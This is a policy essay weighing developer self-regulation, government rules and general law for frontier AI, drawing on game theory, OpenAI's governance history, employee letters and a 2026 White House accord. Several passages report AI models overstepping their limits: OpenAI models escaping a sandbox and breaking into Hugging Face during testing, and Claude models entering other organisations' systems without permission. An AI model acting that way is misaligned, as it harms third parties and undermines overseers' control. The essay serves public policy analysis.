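Racing gets A 4 instead of 3 if B is careful, and 2 instead of 1 if B races. Racing is better for A whatever B does, and the same is true for B, so both race and get 2 when they could have had 3 by being careful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) applied the name to the frontier developers in July.

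Now suppose a government fines anyone who races. Any fine above 1 makes being careful the better choice. With a fine of 1.5, a developer whose rival is careful gets 2.5 by racing and 3 by being careful, and one whose rival races gets 0.5 by racing and 1 by being careful. Both developers are therefore careful, nobody pays the fine, and each is better off by 1 than before. So a company can be sincere when it asks for a law that would restrict it. The fine has to be larger if the government might miss the offence, and must exceed 4 if the chance of catching a racer is one in four.

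A promise has the same effect only if a developer would lose more than 1 in reputation by breaking it. Anthropic, for example, has dropped an earlier commitment to pause.

Conscientious developers can still end up racing, even if they wouldn't enjoy winning by recklessness. Suppose that guilt or fear lowers the payoff from racing alone from 4 to 2.5. A developer that is sure its rival will be careful then has no reason to race, but one that expects its rival to race still does better by racing. With these numbers, a developer must be more than two-thirds confident that its rival will be careful before being careful has the higher expected payoff. It therefore isn't enough for both developers to be sincere unless each also believes that the other is. Outside inspection could help with that, even without a fine.

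Developers can sometimes keep each other careful without government involvement. If they play the original game repeatedly, each can threaten to race in every later round once the other has raced. A developer that races then gains 1 now and loses 1 in each later round, so it can expect no net gain if each round is at least 50 percent likely to lead to another. The threat works less well near AGI, because a company that expects the next model to decide the race has little to fear from later rounds.

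Developers sometimes slow down alone. Axios reported that Altman said the Hugging Face breach had forced OpenAI to pause its model training. But a pause to deal with one incident sets a developer back less than a long pause while rivals keep training.

### Damage that other people would bear

Even a developer with no competitors would have too little reason to be careful. Consider a hypothetical company worth $1 trillion that runs a 1 percent chance of causing $50 trillion in damage to other people. If the damage occurs, its owners lose only the company, so their expected loss is $10 billion, while everyone else's is $500 billion.

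If the project would bring in $20 billion, going ahead is in the owners' financial interest, even though the expected damage to other people is $500 billion. Suppose a safety measure would halve the risk at a cost of $6 billion. It would save other people $250 billion in expected damage but save the owners only $5 billion, so the owners would lose $1 billion by paying for it. The prospect of lawsuits doesn't make the owners bear all the expected damage, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

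A decent chief executive would count the $500 billion as well. But chief executives answer to investors, and they are gaining more of them. Anthropic has gone public, and OpenAI filed preliminary papers for a listing in June, according to Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026). Toner told the Senate that some companies do only as much safety work as the launch date allows, and that they should instead set the date by a safety standard.

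### OpenAI's board and the power to say no

OpenAI's founders foresaw this problem. They put the business under a nonprofit board that had a duty to the company's mission and could dismiss the chief executive. On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it.

After OpenAI's board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, Microsoft announced that it had hired him. OpenAI's staff threatened to quit en masse, as The Elysian recounts. Altman had his job back four days after his removal, according to Good Morning America. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him lost their seats, Wade and Bach (2023) noted that week.

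Toner and Tasha McCauley were two of the three. In an essay for *The Economist* in May 2024, they wrote that they had once believed OpenAI could govern itself, but had concluded that "self-governance cannot reliably withstand the pressure of profit incentives". They also warned governments against regulatory capture. Business Insider's *Former OpenAI board members say the company can't be trusted* (2024) quotes the essay.

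They were parties to the quarrel, and the best evidence against their reading is a review by the law firm WilmerHale, hired by a committee of the new board. According to the summary OpenAI published, WilmerHale found that a breakdown of trust between Altman and the board had caused the dismissal, not worries about product safety, the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but in a hurry, without warning important stakeholders or giving Altman a chance to respond. The board might therefore have won if it had prepared better.

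Sworn testimony in 2026 gave the critics more direct evidence. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former technology chief, said that Altman had told her the company's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip an internal safety board, and that she did not believe he was telling the truth (Dupré, 2026, *Under Threat of Perjury*). She was testifying in a lawsuit brought by Elon Musk, who has a rival AI company. The jury found against Musk (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk’s lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*).

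So the crisis is poor evidence that OpenAI chose profit over safety in 2023, but much better evidence that a board's power is limited. The directors had formal authority to dismiss anyone, but they depended on employees and investors who could leave. A regulator's order doesn't depend on the staff's loyalty in this way.

Then, in December 2024, OpenAI proposed changing the structure itself. The business would have become an ordinary public benefit corporation, a company whose charter names a social purpose as well as profit. According to the campaign coalition Not For Private Gain, the nonprofit would have become a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety. Fortune reported that former employees and the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell signed an open letter opposing the change.

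OpenAI was a Delaware charity with its headquarters in California, so it could not restructure if either state's attorney general objected. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) confirms that the first proposal would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The final version, from October 2025, keeps that oversight. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, appoints every director of the business and can replace them at any time. It started with a 26 percent stake, worth about $130 billion. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, adds that a special class of share lets the foundation keep control of the board even if it sells that stake. The foundation's safety committee can also stop a release.

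Critics doubt that the Foundation will ever use these powers. One told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the Foundation's control "is illusory", because no one had seen it impose its values on the business. By October 2026, nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners. One of the other two is Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September, about six weeks before the deadline OpenAI had agreed with California. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chairman, Taylor (2025), defends the arrangement as the industry's strongest representation of "mission-focused governance" and says that the talks with the attorneys general improved it.

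If he is right about that, the restructuring is a good example of an external guardrail working. OpenAI would have given up the nonprofit's control, but two officials it could not dismiss got it to keep that control. They used charity law, which is far older than AI, so people who prefer general law can also cite the case. It is also hard to repeat, because companies such as Google and Meta have no charity above them for an attorney general to protect.

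### Who may accept the risk for everyone

Another objection is about consent, and it would apply even to a developer that judged every risk correctly. People may take large risks with their own lives, but they usually need permission to take them with other people's. If Amodei's estimate of 10 to 25 percent was anywhere near right, a handful of executives have been accepting a risk on behalf of several billion people who never agreed to it and can't vote them out. Even sincere executives would need that agreement, just as a skilled surgeon still needs the patient's consent.

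In IAI's *We need to democratize AI*, the philosophers Hélène Landemore and John Tasioulas judge those who control AI by whether they are accountable. They found it alarming in 2023 that four board members who had barely explained themselves had so much power over OpenAI. On this view, the board that dismissed Altman lacked accountability, as did the executives it was supposed to restrain.

One answer is that companies such as carmakers and chemical manufacturers impose risks on strangers all the time without a public vote. But they do so under standards that a legislature can tighten, and the harm from a single mistake is limited. Another answer is that nobody consults the people whom a delay would harm either. This is a fair point, and it means that the argument can't show which risk is the right one to take, because it is about who should choose.

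OpenAI appears to accept much of this. Jason Wolfe, who works there, has written that the company wants democratic processes, rather than individual labs, to decide the pace of progress. He also pointed out that the public can't make such decisions without knowing what the companies are training and using internally.

*Should Big Tech Determine if AI Is Safe?* (Center for AI Policy, 2024) states that nobody outside the AI companies could veto a release. That is no longer quite true in the United States. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that in the summer of 2026 federal officials used export controls to hold back models from Anthropic and made OpenAI delay another. They did so with few rules and little transparency, which creates a separate legitimacy problem.

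### Warnings from inside the companies

Wolfe made his remarks as a signatory of *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July 2026 from employees of the frontier developers. It warns that AI capabilities may soon outrun anyone's ability to understand or control them. The signatories write that each company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that ...". They ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for pacing automated AI development.

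The signatories don't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that they wanted the option of a pause, with a third party's support, but not a pause itself. Part of the reason for involving a government is legal. Geoff Penington of OpenAI, who signed, noted that a coordinated slowdown would raise antitrust issues, since competition law restricts what rivals may agree to do.

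According to Willison (2026), the letter had 1,224 signatures at first and 1,324 within days. Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relays a rough estimate that 9.8 percent of staff at Anthropic, 3.3 percent at OpenAI and 1.9 percent at Google and DeepMind had signed by the first evening.

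Those are small shares, but people who didn't sign don't necessarily disagree, and the signatories include many of the most senior researchers. They are most credible about competition, because they feel the pressure themselves and have little to gain by admitting that they can't resist it. They are less credible about what the rules should be, since a coordinated slowdown might also protect whichever company was ahead when it began.

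Drawing on more than two dozen sources, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that by November many employees of the two companies no longer believed the companies' strongest internal models could be released safely. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted to stop training new models entirely. Employees who were familiar with the models told Mills they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

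The sources are anonymous, and "many" could mean a few dozen people or several hundred. Their fear of what executives will do is also not evidence that executives have done it. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back even if doing so put it at a disadvantage, and that it had already delayed part of a recent model's training to improve security.

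Employees were also debating whether to keep future frontier models inside the companies. This would protect the public from misuse, but as Anthropic acknowledged, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." It would also leave the same few executives in charge of the most powerful systems.

### Officials have rivals too

Many people have concluded from this that governments must take over. Within days of Altman's return, Lostri, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2023) wrote in *The Chaos at OpenAI is a Death Knell for AI Self-Regulation* that a society wanting to slow AI down would have to do it through top-down government regulation. Yet nearly every premise of the argument also applies to government officials.

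Governments also race, and their payoffs can be the same as the two developers', but no legislature has authority over them to impose the fine. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), officials who thought it unacceptable to lag behind a rival might tolerate a double-digit risk of losing control of AI. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI who signed the July letter, gave a similar warning and compared the race to the Manhattan Project.

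Governments also leave out some of the harm. Suppose a quarter of the $50 trillion in damage would fall on the company's home country. A government that cared only about its own citizens would count $125 billion of the expected harm to others. That is far more than the $10 billion the company counts, but it would ignore the other $375 billion.

Officials also have their own uses for AI. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reports that the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to allow its technology in domestic mass surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The government wanted Anthropic to drop this limit, and a law that simply moved every decision from Anthropic to the Pentagon would have removed it.

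However, a national government can bind all the developers on its territory, which no developer can do, and voters can remove it. These advantages are real in a race between American companies but much smaller in a race between the United States and China, where the two governments would have to agree on limits and find a way to verify them.

The argument supports the view that nobody, including the state, should be the only judge of their own conduct. Caputo (2024) argues in *What AI Labs Can Learn From Independent Agencies About Self-Regulation* that a developer's safety teams will be largely ineffective unless they are independent of the people they are meant to restrain. The same applies to a government testing centre whose director can be dismissed by a president who wants to win the AI race. Landemore and Tasioulas distrust both company boards and the "sluggish bureaucracy of state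 regulation", and would rather make corporate governance more representative. Their proposal would still need someone to stop a company from changing its structure back. When OpenAI tried to do this, it took two attorneys general to stop it.

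## The case for relying on developers' own commitments

People who would leave the limits to developers don't have to think that every chief executive is trustworthy. They can accept that competition tempts companies to cut corners and still expect a legislature to do worse, because it would be writing detailed rules for machines that its members barely know. They make four claims:

- Developers know their own systems best.
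- A company can change its policy in weeks, and a legislature takes years to change a statute.
- Judgement works better than fixed rules when nobody can foresee the dangers.
- Practices that companies try voluntarily show legislators what works.

President Trump took this side in September 2026, when he told reporters that AI companies "understand that they have to self-police" (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Amodei accepts much of the reasoning too, but he now wants laws as well.

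### What developers know and how fast they can act

A developer's staff work with a model for months before anyone else sees it. They know what they trained it on, which tests it failed and what odd things it did, and they can change the training and try again. Amodei thinks the risk of disaster depends on how carefully a company trains its models, how well it can look inside them, and whether it holds one back when something looks wrong. He rejects the idea that AI is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. Engineers make many of the choices that affect this risk during ordinary work, when no inspector is present.

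But the people who know about a danger may not be the ones who decide what to do about it. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, relays a New York Times report that OpenAI executives brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. If that is right, the company had the expertise this argument relies on, and it made no difference. A regulator can also hire engineers or require developers to share what they know. Developers' expertise is therefore a good reason to consult them, but a weaker reason to let them decide.

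The claim about speed has better evidence. OpenAI disclosed its models' sandbox escape in July 2026, and by the end of September six companies had promised to prevent their models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. Few legislatures could respond to a new kind of accident in under three months. The promise came well before the controls, though, since the companies later gave themselves until the end of January 2027 to put minimum standards in place.

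The third claim, about judgement, can again be illustrated with made-up numbers. Suppose legislators list the dangers they can think of, and the list covers 60 percent of the dangers that AGI really brings. A developer can respond to anything it notices, but because of commercial pressure it acts on only 70 percent of all the dangers. The developer still does better than the list, but it would do worse if the pressure increased and it acted on only 50 percent.

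A government could also combine rules with the developer's own judgement. If the developer must deal with every danger on the list and also acts on half of those the list leaves out, it will respond to 80 percent of the dangers. Someone who wants judgement instead of rules therefore has to show that rules make judgement worse. They might, because safety staff could end up spending their days on paperwork, and a company that pays a fine for every escape has less reason to look for escapes. No one knows how large that effect would be at a frontier developer.

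### One if-then commitment from start to finish

A safety framework is supposed to discipline a developer's judgement by requiring the developer to state in advance what would change its mind. Anthropic's release of Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 is an example.

Anthropic's policy at the time named a dangerous capability: significantly helping people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons and use them. If the company couldn't rule out that a model had this capability, it had to apply stronger safeguards, called AI Safety Level 3.

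Anthropic then ran several tests on the model. In one, small groups of people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The group with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and the group that also had Claude Opus 4 scored 63 percent.

This didn't prove that the model had the capability, because the groups were small and someone with a good plan still has to carry it out. But Anthropic could no longer rule the capability out, as it had for earlier models, so it applied the safeguards. Separate AI systems filtered users' requests and the model's answers as they appeared, blocking those that seemed likely to help with such weapons. Other safeguards protected the model's weights from theft, for example by limiting how fast data could leave the computers that held them.

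Supporters of self-regulation can fairly point out that a law covering only models with a proven ability to help make weapons would have missed Opus 4. Anthropic acted because it suspected the model might have that ability. But Anthropic also wrote the threshold, designed the tests, interpreted the results and chose the safeguards. If its executives had interpreted the same results more optimistically, nobody outside the company could have overruled them.

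### The race to the top

Amodei responds to the problem of competition by arguing that companies can also compete on safety. He calls this a "Race to the Top", in which one company shows that a responsible practice is possible and its rivals copy it because they would lose something by not doing so. He says the term doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

Amodei's most detailed example is hiring. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many joined because they approved of one of its practices. He asks each of them to tell the companies they turned down that this was why. Once a few have done so, he writes, the other companies "become much more interested" in the practice. He says customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

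Rivals can also imitate what a company publishes, including its technical methods. Anthropic published its safety framework in September 2023, followed by OpenAI in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That same month, sixteen companies signed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and each promised to publish a framework focused on severe risks before the next summit, in France. In 2025, California made such frameworks compulsory for large frontier developers through SB 53.

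This sequence is the best support for the claim that legislators learn what works from voluntary practice. California's legislators didn't have to invent the safety framework, because several companies already had one. The sequence is weaker evidence that the frameworks reduce risk. A practice can spread because it is easy or looks good, and legislators who copy existing industry practice may never require anything the industry would find hard.

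In the two-developer game described earlier, racing was worth 1 more than being careful, whatever the other developer did. If recruits and customers punish a reckless company by more than 1, being careful becomes the better choice without government fines. But recruits and customers can only punish what they can see. They can see whether a company has published a framework, but they can't easily see which model it is running internally or how hard it looked for a problem before deciding there wasn't one.

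Most of the evidence about hiring is Amodei's account of his own company. He also admits to "a real tension" in the strategy. A leading company has more influence over its rivals, but its lead also speeds up the whole field. He believes Anthropic's record vindicates the approach overall, and says the company has many times given up revenue or part of its lead for its mission.

He no longer thinks this is enough. He argues that AI is improving so fast that developers need to slow down as well as steer, and he wants legislation to make them do so.

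### Company structures and who can override them

A race to the top depends on company leaders continuing to want it. Anthropic and OpenAI have both built provisions into their legal structures to hold the company to its mission if its leaders change or lose their resolve.

Both businesses are public benefit corporations. In Delaware, the directors of such a company must balance the shareholders' financial interests against a stated public benefit and the interests of the people the company affects. If the directors get the balance wrong, shareholders with enough shares can sue, but the other people affected can't. The status therefore protects a board that wants to put safety ahead of profit but does little to make a reluctant board do so.

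Anthropic added the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a small group of trustees who have no financial stake in the company. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect a growing number of Anthropic's directors, eventually a majority. It has no direct power over releases, so trustees who thought a model was too dangerous would have to work through the directors they had chosen. OpenAI's foundation kept its powers over the business after the 2025 restructuring.

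| Structure | What it is meant to secure | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Public benefit corporation | Directors may put the mission ahead of profit | Shareholders, who can vote to drop the status |
| Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust | People with no financial stake choose a majority of the directors | A large enough supermajority of shareholders, without the trustees' consent, as Anthropic designed it in 2023 |
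| OpenAI Foundation | A charity appoints and can replace every director of the business | The foundation's own directors, by not using the power; the attorneys general of Delaware and California can hold it to the terms they agreed |

The first kind of override has already happened at another developer. CNBC reported in 2025 that Musk's xAI, which started as a public benefit corporation, had quietly given up that status in 2024.

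Anthropic's trust is harder to remove, but the supermajority rule lets investors make the final decision if enough of them agree. Anthropic's decision to sell shares to the public therefore mattered, because it changed who the investors were. According to Basu, the company did warn prospective buyers in its leaked prospectus that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Altman said at about the same time that OpenAI would delay its own listing until it could "make confident safety decisions".

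At Meta, by contrast, Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the shareholder votes, so investors can't force him to abandon a precaution he believes in or to adopt one he opposes. If a company's safety depends on its leader's intentions, this structure is the most secure, provided the leader has the right intentions and keeps them.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

Zuckerberg was also behind the most ambitious attempt so far to get developers to regulate themselves together. Gold (2026), in *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge*, traced the idea to a White House state dinner for China's president, Xi Jinping, the week before the signing. Zuckerberg pitched the plan at the dinner and drafted it afterwards, according to reports collected in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026).

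The result was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for AI. Trump signed the accord on 29 September 2026 with Amodei for Anthropic, Zuckerberg for Meta, Brockman for OpenAI, Sundar Pichai for Google, Jensen Huang for Nvidia and Musk for xAI, now part of SpaceX. Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but didn't sign.

Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) gives most of the text. Each company promised four layers of control:

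1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and in use. These cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and are also meant to ensure that models don't hack into systems or access them in unintended ways.
2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets problems fixed.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator that makes its own assessment of whether the controls work.
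4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The words about hacking were a response to recent events. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, recounts that Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and that OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. According to the text, it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time.

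Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it is not legally binding. It had no deadlines until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force, chaired by the Director of National Intelligence, Jay Clayton. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls by 31 December 2026, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that the companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet by 31 January to review compliance.

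A company that misses these dates faces no penalty (Faisal, 2026, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*). The auditors also have no deadline for finishing their work. They may have little to audit at first, because companies must hire them a month before the minimum standards are due.

The accord has some value even without penalties. The companies made their promises to a government that had used export controls that summer to hold back models, so they had some reason to keep it happy. Stan (2026) writes in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force told them in October to report rogue behaviour by their models and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility". But officials can apply this kind of pressure to one company and not another, or drop it whenever the president loses interest.

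### Reactions to the accord

Even the signatories and their allies disagreed about what the accord had achieved. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, wrote that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu took to mean that Sacks considered the job done.

The libertarian Cato Institute, which usually opposes new regulation, welcomed the accord with reservations. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londono (2026) calls it "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard for self-regulation, but finds that it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

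Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, argues in *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough* (Brookings Institution, 2026) that the pact's design leaves companies free to define the scope and scale of their own oversight. He had made the broader point that "power does not regulate itself" in *The empty national AI policy framework*, which discussed an earlier Trump administration plan.

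The text of the accord supports him. The external auditor assesses whether a company's controls are "operating as intended", and the company decides what is intended. An auditor could therefore truthfully report that weak controls were working as designed. The auditor would still catch a company that claimed to have a control and didn't, which is useful, but nobody outside the company has the job of deciding whether the controls are strong enough.

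Wheeler objects to who sets the standard, and a government could address that objection while still using the companies' expertise. When AI companies offered in the summer of 2026 to set standards jointly with the G7 governments, Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) recommended accepting, provided that governments and civil society took part and the resulting standards could be enforced. The Atlantic Council's *What could make AI self-regulation work?* (2026) similarly expects the accord to need binding enforcement or federal oversight.

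### Loosening a policy under pressure

That freedom is the main difficulty with relying on developers. A company that can tighten its policy in weeks can loosen it just as quickly. It will be most tempted to do so when a valuable model is nearly ready, a rival is about to release one, and the safety tests have gone badly, which are the circumstances it wrote the policy for. The signatories of the Seoul commitments kept this freedom by stating that their approaches "may evolve in the future", though they must explain any changes in public. Anthropic has already used it to drop its commitment to pause.

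This can happen without anyone acting in bad faith. The people who set a threshold usually know it was partly a guess, and there are nearly always respectable technical reasons to think it was too strict. There may be equally good reasons to think it was too lax, but as a release date approaches, executives are likely to find the first kind more persuasive.

The best reply is that some early guesses were too strict, and a company that could never correct them would have to follow a rule it knew to be wrong. A company that expected this would probably write vaguer promises. Keeping a promise to pause could even make the public less safe if it only let a less careful rival take the lead. Loosening a policy openly also has consequences for the company, because employees can protest or leave and recruits can go elsewhere. It also shows legislators which promise was too hard for a company to keep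 alone. Legislatures weaken their laws under pressure as well.

This is a good defence of a developer's right to revise its policy, but not of a right to do so alone and without notice. A company could be free to tighten its policy at any time but to loosen it only after, say, 90 days' notice, or only with the consent of people who have no stake in the release. It would keep nearly all the flexibility that helps with unforeseen dangers. But if these limits are only company policy, the company can drop them too, so somebody outside would have to enforce them.

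California's SB 53 does a little to hold large developers to their own commitments. A large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek a fine if the company violates its published framework, but the company can avoid the fine by weakening the framework first.

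## The case for general law and for answering harms as they appear

Some people would rather leave AI to the courts and regulators that already deal with cars, medicines and fraud than write special rules for AGI. They would add new rules only when a particular harm appears. They also would not rely on developers' promises, because a developer can weaken its own safety framework but cannot weaken the law of negligence.

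Those who favor relying on general law and answering harms as they appear argue that society will have time to adjust, that early restrictions prevent benefits that nobody then gets to see, and that a country that restricts its own developers gives China the lead.

### How a capability becomes an effect

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, made the case for adjustment in *AI as Normal Technology*, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in 2025. They also apply "normal" to technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They mean that AI's effects depend on what people and institutions do with it, and that the largest effects will take decades.

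They separate four things that people often confuse. Invention is a new method, such as the language model. Innovation is a product built on that method. Adoption is a person's or company's decision to use the product, and diffusion is the wider spread of its use, which may require companies, habits and laws to change. Invention can be very fast without speeding up the other three.

Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central generating station. The gains came after owners redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. Narayanan and Kapoor see signs of the same lag with AI. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. Adoption is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. Epic's tool for predicting sepsis did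 well in internal tests, then missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals.

The same lag appears in the work of one person. The blogger dynomight (2026), in *Scattered thoughts on how doing math feels these days*, reports that AI often does in minutes what used to take hours, yet raises the blogger's overall productivity at mathematics by only about 50 percent, because it is good at some steps and bad at others. The arithmetic is simple. If AI does a share *f* of a job instantly and people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes

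1 / (1 − *f*)

times as fast. A 50 percent gain corresponds to a share of one-third. At 80 percent the job goes five times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. A small amount of remaining human work can therefore hold back an entire process, which supports Narayanan and Kapoor. It also means that automating the last few steps could matter more than automating all the others.

### Resilience instead of restriction

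If harm comes from use, regulators can control it at the point of use. A medical regulator can judge a diagnostic tool without a theory of AGI. Regulators can also write rules after an accident. Automated trading probably played a part in the "Flash Crash" of 2010, which led to new circuit breakers that halt trading.

Narayanan and Kapoor admit that this works better in some fields than in others. When a vehicle crashes, people can usually trace the cause, and the manufacturer's reputation suffers immediately. Researchers still dispute what harm social media's recommendation algorithms have done, and regulators have been slow to act.

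For the dangers that regulators miss, they recommend resilience, the ability to absorb a shock and keep functioning. In phishing, for example, a request for a persuasive email doesn't reveal whether the user is a marketer or a thief, so a model trained to refuse will either obstruct honest users or miss criminals. Email filters and safer browsers work against fraudulent messages whoever wrote them. Similarly, companies that sell synthetic DNA can screen every order, whether or not the customer used AI.

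They contrast this with nonproliferation, or limiting who can have powerful AI, for example by licensing developers or banning the publication of weights. They object that everyone then depends on a single barrier. If someone steals the weights, or training becomes cheap, there may be no other protection in place.

They also reject compromise for its own sake, because a measure that helps in one possible future can do damage in another:

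| Measure | If AI's effects come through slow adoption | If an AI system could escape human control |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting, early warning and whistleblower protection | Helps | Helps |
| Openly published models | Spreads defensive tools and adds competition | May make the system harder to contain |
| Licences for powerful models | Concentrates power in a few companies | May make developers easier to monitor |

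Narayanan and Kapoor recommend the measures in the top row to everyone. They would pursue open models cautiously and be ready to change course. A law requiring incident reporting would be an external guardrail, so they object only to particular guardrails. A legal review in Jotwell adds that their argument doesn't extend to laws against harms that AI already causes, such as deepfakes.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, which they published with the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, describes more exactly what they oppose. An intervention is more "extraordinary" the more it restricts people because of harms that have not yet happened, burdens toolmakers instead of the people who misuse the tools, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The export-control orders that held back American models that summer fit all three criteria fairly well. A testing law that Congress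 had debated and passed would not fit the third.

### AI at work inside its developer

Slow adoption doesn't protect society from AI that acts before anyone outside the company has adopted it. Developers also adopt their own AI faster than other customers do. Without having to rebuild any factories, Anthropic went from using Claude to write a low single-digit percentage of its merged code to using it to write most of that code in about 15 months, according to company figures in Ken Huang's commentary on Anthropic's essay about recursive self-improvement.

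Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in 2025 that AI's risks arise mainly from deployment, and that organisations would test a system in minor roles before trusting it with important ones. But the OpenAI models that broke into Hugging Face did so during testing, when no sector regulator was watching because there was no product or customer. Resilience is still a partial answer, since better security at Hugging Face would have helped against both the models and human intruders.

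The two researchers have conceded more on this than their critics sometimes acknowledge. In their May reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who agrees with them about jobs but not about safety, they accepted that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. In July, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework as correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurs, perhaps through recursive self-improvement.

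In September, Narayanan responded to new data from Anthropic about how much of the company's work AI does. He pointed out that many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet still need people and have sped up only moderately. He expects something similar in research, with people keeping the tasks that are hard to specify. He welcomes this bottleneck because it gives people chances to supervise. But a closed loop, in which AI runs the entire research process, could remove those chances. He called such a loop a more important and more tractable target for regulation than computing power.

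This is a large concession, because a rule against closing the loop would apply to a developer's internal research before there was any product or harm. But Narayanan thinks the loop is some way off. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) report that expert reviewers firmly rejected papers written by AI agents that had been set open-ended research problems. They distinguish such problems from tasks whose results a computer can check, where AI has advanced rapidly. The findings date from July, before GPT-6 Astra, and the researchers plan to repeat the test with newer models.

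Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, separates three predictions: AI will soon automate AI research, this will soon produce AI far beyond human ability, and such AI will then transform the world very quickly. The history of electricity is evidence mainly against the third. Even if only the first two came true and the economy changed little, a developer could still lose control of a system.

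The case for answering harms as they appear is strong for employment, education and most commercial uses, where people will have time to see problems and respond, but it is weak for dangers that begin inside the organization developing the AI.

### What delay would cost

Adam Thierer, an American policy analyst, gave the second argument its best-known name in his book *Permissionless Innovation* (2014). He would let people try new technologies by default and require anyone who wants to block a technology to make a compelling case that serious harm will follow. This reverses the burden of proof in the strong precautionary principle.

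Officials also tend to see only the harm a product causes, not the harm of delaying it. A patient injured by a faulty product can name the manufacturer and hire a lawyer, but one who dies because a treatment arrived three years late probably never learns of the delay. Amodei, who believes AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

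The American government's treatment of encryption in the 1990s is a good example of how restricting a technology can do harm. Fearing that criminals would communicate in secret, officials restricted exports of encryption software, proposed compulsory "backdoors" for the government, and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released such software. As Kapoor and Narayanan recount, court rulings and executive action eventually undid these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online shopping and banking. Had the restrictions lasted, the public might never have known what it was missing. But society could live with the danger from encryption, so we can learn little from this example about dangers that society could not live with.

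Whether a rule that delays AI is worth having depends heavily on the size of the danger, as a rough calculation shows. About 60 million people die each year. If AI would eventually prevent one in ten of these deaths, a rule that postpones this by a full year would lead to 6 million more deaths. With about 8 billion people alive, the rule would still save more lives than are lost to the delay if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than 0.075 percentage points. If the worst plausible disaster would kill one million people, the rule isn't worth having even if it is certain to prevent that disaster.

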